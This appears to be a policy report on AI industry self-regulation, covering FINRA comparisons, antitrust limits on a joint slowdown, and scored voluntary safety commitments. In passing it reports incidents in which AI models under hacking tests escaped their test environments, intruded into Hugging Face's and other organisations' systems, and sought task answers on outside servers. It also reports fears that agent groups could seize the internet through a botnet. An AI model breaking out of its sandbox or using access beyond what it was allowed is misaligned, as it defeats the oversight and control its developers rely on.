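Stockbrokers compete directly for customers, as AI companies do. In the United States they answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry pays for. It writes rules, inspects over 3,000 firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and for outages, among other failings.

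FINRA draws this power from statute. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Membership was optional at first, but since 1983 nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has had to join. An expelled firm can't carry on that business, so a firm would normally lose far more by being expelled than it would earn by cheating.

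The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can punish FINRA itself for failing to enforce the law. This oversight limits the danger that established firms will use the rules against newcomers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

INPO and FINRA could both inspect their members, and both had a government agency behind them. A firm that left either body risked its business. Responsible Care in the 1990s had none of these advantages. Andrew King, who studied it with Lenox, similarly says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. Three industries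 are too few to prove a rule, but the payoff table gives a good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The AI industry's closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six members did not include Elon Musk's AI company or the Chinese developers.

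The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks, and helped set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their systems, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

This could be useful even without penalties, for the same reason that Responsible Care may have prevented accidents. A developer that learns how criminals got around a rival's safeguards can fix its own. If OpenAI had warned the other members in late May 2026, when its staff first saw models reaching the internet without permission, Anthropic might have found its own models' intrusions weeks sooner.

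But the forum has no published power to inspect a member, fine it or delay a release. It could not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests in July. A company that lost its membership would lose some information and standing, but it could go on training and selling models. The forum therefore fails the conditions on authority, consequences and exit.

The forum's members could try to copy INPO by sending engineers into one another's laboratories. An outside team at OpenAI in June might have asked why models were reaching the internet, or it might have missed the problem, as Anthropic did in its own tests. OpenAI would have had to show its unreleased research to its closest competitors, a far greater sacrifice than any nuclear utility made. Inspectors from an independent body would reduce that concern, but the forum would still need a way to punish a company that ignored them.

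### Why competition law restricts penalties

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, bans agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Customers who win a lawsuit can recover three times their losses, and the government can prosecute the worst offences as crimes.

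A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had a code that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that competitors couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The court left lawmakers to decide whether price competition was safe in every case.

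European law also forbids competitors to agree to hold back a technology. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had the technology to remove more of the harmful nitrogen oxides, but agreed between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of their other discussions, including work on a standard filler neck for the tanks that held the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

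Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to be less clean, AI companies would be agreeing to be more careful. This difference would help them argue that their agreement benefits customers, but after the 1978 ruling that argument wouldn't be enough in an American court. They would have to show that the agreement improves competition, for example by giving customers reliable information about which models are safe.

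Penalties add a further risk. If several cloud companies agreed not to host a developer that broke a safety code, the developer could sue them for an illegal boycott. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because competitors have misused safety codes before. People linked to a manufacturer of boiler parts once used their positions in an engineering society to obtain an official letter suggesting that a rival's product was unsafe. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

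FINRA can punish brokers because Congress gave it that role and the SEC supervises it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the New York Stock Exchange could face an antitrust suit for cutting off two dealers without a hearing, since no agency could review that decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC could review, from an antitrust challenge. Supervision by a public agency thus makes a private penalty more credible and easier to defend in court.

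### The September 2026 call to slow down

A joint slowdown became an urgent question for AI companies in 2026. By June, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead was warning in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government support.

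On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face intrusion had shown how a group of AI agents could go badly wrong. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't propose that companies stop training models.

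Amodei proposed that companies first give evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators inside each laboratory would give each company some assurance about what the others were doing. That could help with the hidden cheating that makes the two-company bargain fragile, but it wouldn't penalize a company that cheated.

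Altman agreed the same day and made the same promise on evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. None of these statements set a speed limit or consequences for a company that exceeded it.

Amodei recognised the legal problem. He wrote that the government should help the companies talk, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

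Four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

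Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. It also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. A day after that refusal, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

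The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. American courts don't infer one merely because competitors say or do similar things, and several executives can agree with an essay without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement could be more damaging because it confirms direct contact, but that contact may have concerned safety methods rather than the pace of progress. The plaintiffs must also show that customers lost something, which could be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models at their usual speed.

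Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers may advise against joint safety work, even if it is probably legal, because a court case could cost millions and expose internal documents. The risk of a lawsuit also gives companies an excuse to avoid commitments they never wanted to make.

### What rivals may agree on

The risk for AI companies depends mainly on how far an agreement limits their freedom to compete. Under American law, the main options run roughly from safest to most dangerous:

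| What the companies agree to do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress or a regulator for safety rules | Very low, because the law protects joint appeals to government |
| Warn one another about attacks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Carry out safety research or design tests together | Usually low, if each company decides how to use the results |
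| Adopt the same minimum safety standard | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out smaller rivals |
| Refuse to deal with a company that breaks the standard | High |
| Set a joint pause, release dates or a limit on progress | Very high |

A safety standard can slow companies down without a direct agreement on speed. If they all promised not to release a model until it had passed a test of whether it could help with biological weapons, they might each lose several months. They would still compete, because a company that made its model safe sooner could release it sooner. A promise to limit improvement to a fixed amount each year would remove that reward. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group that favours more collaboration between companies, counts suppressing innovation among the harms that antitrust law should prevent.

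Companies can reduce the uncertainty before they act by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. They can also register a joint research venture, which generally limits a successful plaintiff to actual losses instead of triple damages. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave the laboratories more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. However, a favourable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop customers from suing, and neither would an informal waiver of the kind Amodei requested unless Congress put it into law.

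Congress seems unlikely to give the companies a broad antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let them work together under one, because they could use it to stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A narrower bipartisan bill from July may have better prospects. It would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

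In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they began asking the public what should replace them. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends a safe harbour for sharing data that is anonymous, combined from many companies or out of date. This would help companies share safety statistics, but it would help less with urgent warnings, which have to be specific and recent.

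*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state could go further than guidance. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to private conduct that a state has clearly chosen to permit and actively supervises. California, for example, could let developers agree on a safety standard and have officials review the standard and any penalties. The state would need staff who could judge the technical details, because courts don't count approval without real review as active supervision. This would bring AI closer to the arrangement that gives FINRA its power, but it wouldn't protect the companies from European competition law.

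Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. European law exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, if customers get a fair share of those benefits and some competition remains. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but a company that misjudges the law can still be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

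By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If a statute set those limits, the companies wouldn't have to agree on them, and a public authority, rather than rival companies, would enforce them.

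## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

A company runs little antitrust risk when it makes a safety promise on its own, because it doesn't need its rivals' agreement. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, both to governments and in their own policies. They have kept some, but for many others they have published no evidence either way. A few companies have loosened demanding promises before their models reached the point where those promises would apply.

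### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
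3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy
4. reward outsiders for reporting flaws
5. make AI-generated audio and images identifiable
6. publish what their models can and can't do, along with safety test results
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

Much of the wording in the voluntary commitments was vague. For example, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without saying how much power the teams should have. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies complied. Although no company could rewrite the shared text alone, any of them could stop following it without penalty.

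Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish its own framework for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 companies that published one and six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Those six had visibly broken their promise, but no one had the authority to penalise them.

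### What 16 companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff reach its model weights. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

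On average, companies earned a little over half of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the earlier signing date probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the gap doesn't show that signing early made companies more careful.

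Some points were easy to earn. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for making AI-generated audio and images identifiable, but half the companies didn't make models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

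The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, but each met only two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Weak protection would be serious because a thief with the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

However, the study gives companies no credit for steps they didn't disclose. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may keep its security arrangements secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signers also develop few models of their own and have few weights to protect. The 17% therefore measures what companies disclosed about their security, which may be far less than what they did. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three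 indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without signing.

OpenAI had the highest score, but that did not prevent the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Its models escaped while it was running the kind of hacking test it had promised to carry out. None of the 30 indicators covered whether a company isolates the models it is testing.

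### From a capability test to a safeguard

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. Most contain some form of if-then rule requiring the company to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

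In 2025, Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons worked roughly as follows:

1. **Threshold:** A model crosses the line if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
2. **Test:** Staff measure the model's abilities and must make the case that it is still well short of the threshold.
3. **Decision:** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether the case is good enough.
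4. **Response:** If it isn't, the company must apply a stricter set of safeguards known as ASL-3. These include filters that scan users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, and better security for the weights.
5. **Fallback:** Without adequate safeguards, the company must not train or release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment.

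Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When it announced a new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that the test had turned out to be much less clear than the company had assumed when it wrote the rule. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

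Anthropic chose caution and added the safeguards. Another company with equally unclear results could decide that its model had not crossed the threshold, and an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken its rule.

OpenAI made a similar decision under its framework in 2026. The framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

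The rule placed a real burden on OpenAI, whose new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI was revising the framework just as a model neared its highest threshold. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

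### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance. A statement that a company "may" do something earned a lower score than a firm promise. The table gives the results for six of the companies.

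| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
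| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The last row is harder to excuse, because it shows that a company could score three times the median just by copying promises that at least one other company had already made.

The median score was 6% for safeguards against losing control of a model, the danger closest to what happened at Hugging Face. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. None defined the level of risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify.

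These grades apply to documents, not conduct. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A company with good but unpublished practices could score too low. The researchers disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

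### Promises that companies loosened

Companies can change their own safety frameworks without outside approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Google DeepMind says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates. At OpenAI, leaders make the final decisions on safeguards, although the board can reverse them.

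Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and Anthropic publishes a log of its own changes. Between them, these records show several promises becoming weaker:

| Date | Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Weight security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a state |
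| August 2025 | xAI | Outside teams will test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted documents |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is a substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | A firm promise to delay applies only in certain competitive situations |
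| July 2026 | Anthropic | All staff with regular clearance see full risk reports | At least 200 employees see them |

Loosening a safety rule doesn't always reduce safety. When Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first had to apply the standard.

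xAI's change is harder to defend. A draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August left them out. The company thus avoided the rule by never adopting it.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to hold back unsafe models regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. Some of the security its old policy seemed to require was also more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

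Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

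Both views can be correct. A promise to pause would have mattered most when pausing was expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise before then. But it explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks allow a company to do less if its competitors do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets it justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic attack possible. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

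Each clause is reasonable for a single company. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back a similar one protects few people and loses the careful company customers. But when several companies adopt such clauses, risk can rise across the industry. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 5% riskier than the other's latest. If they take turns and use the full allowance each time, the risk more than doubles after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

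Anthropic's current policy tries to make comparison with rivals a reason for more caution. It applies to models that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads the race to build such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary.

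Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It can go ahead by arguing that its own models add little to the danger, but if that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

### Promises that companies strengthened

Anthropic's 2026 policy removed some duties and added others. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and say whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers.

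OpenAI and Anthropic went further after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began letting staff from four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has started a similar arrangement, and a White House accord in September encouraged other companies to do the same.

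On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

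The 14-day promise translates easily into a duty that Anthropic could breach, unlike most earlier commitments, but it is very modest. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called it "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström imagines AI improving itself through six more generations of Claude before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Amodei describes the promise as an experiment and a "first small step".

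Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current on 2 December, so the policy didn't yet include the wait or the release pause. The requirement that the board approve policy changes therefore didn't protect either of them.

### Microsoft's code for its models

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the company's models but not its staff. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must also fail a task if it can only finish it by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

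Models that reliably followed such rules would have given up on the unsolved hacking tasks in July instead of looking for answers on Hugging Face's servers. But the code would not have bound the leaders who let the tests resume, and an engineer who skips a safety test doesn't breach it. The code will work only if Microsoft manages to train its models to follow it, and Microsoft also decides what happens when they don't.

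### Do voluntary promises do any good?

Companies can make and revise voluntary promises faster than legislatures can pass and amend laws. Anthropic had a working policy two years before California passed SB 53, and it has revised that policy four times since February 2026 as problems came to light. Voluntary promises also let companies find out which rules work before anyone makes them compulsory. For instance, Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds is a warning to lawmakers who might want to write a single test into a statute.

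A promise can also change a company from within. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, explains that responsible scaling policies were meant to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. A team that can't launch its model without a safeguard has a strong reason to build the safeguard in time. Anthropic credits its policy with speeding up work on its weapons filters, and some other companies have since added similar filters.

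Amodei argues that good practices also spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies almost always take more interest in those practices after a few people do. This is Amodei's own account, and such pressure works best for practices that job candidates can see and that are easy to copy.

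Some of the promises became models for law. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks much like those the companies invented.

The main objection is that the companies define the danger, run the tests and judge their own results. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had completed a goal three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who had been offered rewards for getting past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set the goal, chose the comparison and graded the outcome. The result may well be right, but a company that only wanted to look good could have followed the same procedure.

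Outside checks under the policy are also limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if both the public version leaves out important information and a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

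Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and in July 2026 it clarified what would count. Suppose the rate of progress would have fallen by half without AI's help, but AI keeps it at its usual level. AI has then doubled the rate, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress hasn't sped up. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition is defensible, but it postpones the compulsory review, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

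Outsiders can sometimes enforce a promise. California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, and a company that misleads customers about safety may break consumer law. However, the risk of penalties gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who expects a fine for every broken promise will prefer to write that the company "may" do something rather than that it "will", and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability.

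## What can political pressure obtain, and how long does it last?

Political pressure can push companies to promise more on safety, even when no law applies. Officials, voters, campaigners, investors and employees can threaten something a company values, such as a contract, a favourable law or the loyalty of its researchers. They can act within days, while passing a statute may take years. But a company that makes a promise under pressure has less reason to keep it once the pressure eases.

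### Who can put pressure on an AI company

A legislature can threaten to pass a law, and officials can criticise a company in public. Companies take criticism more seriously if the critic has legal powers, such as the power to open an investigation.

A government can also set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality. New contracts had to make suppliers pay for removing a model if they broke that condition. An administration could require safety tests in the same way without waiting for Congress. However, the requirement would bind only companies that wanted the contract, and a later administration could just as easily require fewer safeguards.

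Campaigners usually need an official to act for them. When OpenAI planned to end its non-profit parent's control of its business, California charities and former employees objected. They appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the non-profit. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

Employees have leverage because they can threaten to leave, and AI researchers are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But employees don't always press for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and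 Altman returned within a week. Many of those employees owned equity that the crisis could have made worthless.

Investors have mixed motives too, since a shareholder who fears lawsuits may want more testing, but one who has paid for rapid growth may not want a delay. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for a share sale that also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

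### Why a company might act before a law exists

The prospect that government will impose rules on an industry that doesn't restrain itself is called a regulatory threat. A company can reduce the threat by doing voluntarily part of what a law would require. Let *L* be what the law would cost the company, *q* the probability that it passes if the company does nothing, and *r* the lower probability if the company adopts a voluntary programme. The programme saves money if its cost, *C*, is small enough:

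(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million a year, and a voluntary programme would cut the chance of the law passing from 40% to 20%. The programme is then worth $100 million a year to the company, so spending $60 million a year on it makes financial sense. If an election later makes the law unlikely, the programme might cut the chance only from 10% to 5%. It would then be worth $25 million a year, less than it costs, and the company would have a financial reason to drop it.

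In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a theory of this kind that also took account of the people who want the law. Campaigning takes time and money, so a company only has to do enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

Some invented figures show how this works. A strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to the people who live near a group of factories. Campaigning for it would cost them $30 million and succeed half the time. If the factories voluntarily make improvements worth $40 million, the law would be worth only another $60 million to the residents. With an even chance of success, they could expect to gain $30 million by campaigning, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. If campaigning cost only $10 million, the factories would have to make improvements worth $80 million to prevent it.

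Both sides can benefit. The factories give the residents $40 million without a campaign, while the residents could expect an average gain of $20 million after costs from the expensive campaign. But the residents get much less than they would have received under the law, and the amount depends on how well organised they are.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this prediction with data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They used membership of conservation groups in each state as a measure of how easily citizens could organise. As predicted, emissions fell more in states where membership was higher.

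Regulatory threat can't be observed directly. Membership of conservation groups is a rough substitute, because states with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or customers who avoid polluters. Still, the result fits King and Lenox's findings on Responsible Care. Outside pressure may have reduced pollution across the chemical industry even though joining the programme didn't.

Campaigners against pollution were also helped by being able to look up each year how much each factory had released. No comparable public record exists of how often AI models get out of their test environments.

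### From the summer's intrusions to the White House

The Trump administration already preferred voluntary measures before the intrusion into Hugging Face. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch.

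The pressure grew over the summer. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems, Meta reported a testing incident of its own in August. In mid-September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

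The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which reports the poll, also describes communities across the country resisting data centres because of electricity bills and other effects. This resistance was a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections on 3 November. A planned data centre can decide how a town votes, while the worry about AI that people report to pollsters may not affect their vote.

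On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies the same day and signed an agreement with them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

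1. **Controls on the models.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
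4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company acts on them.

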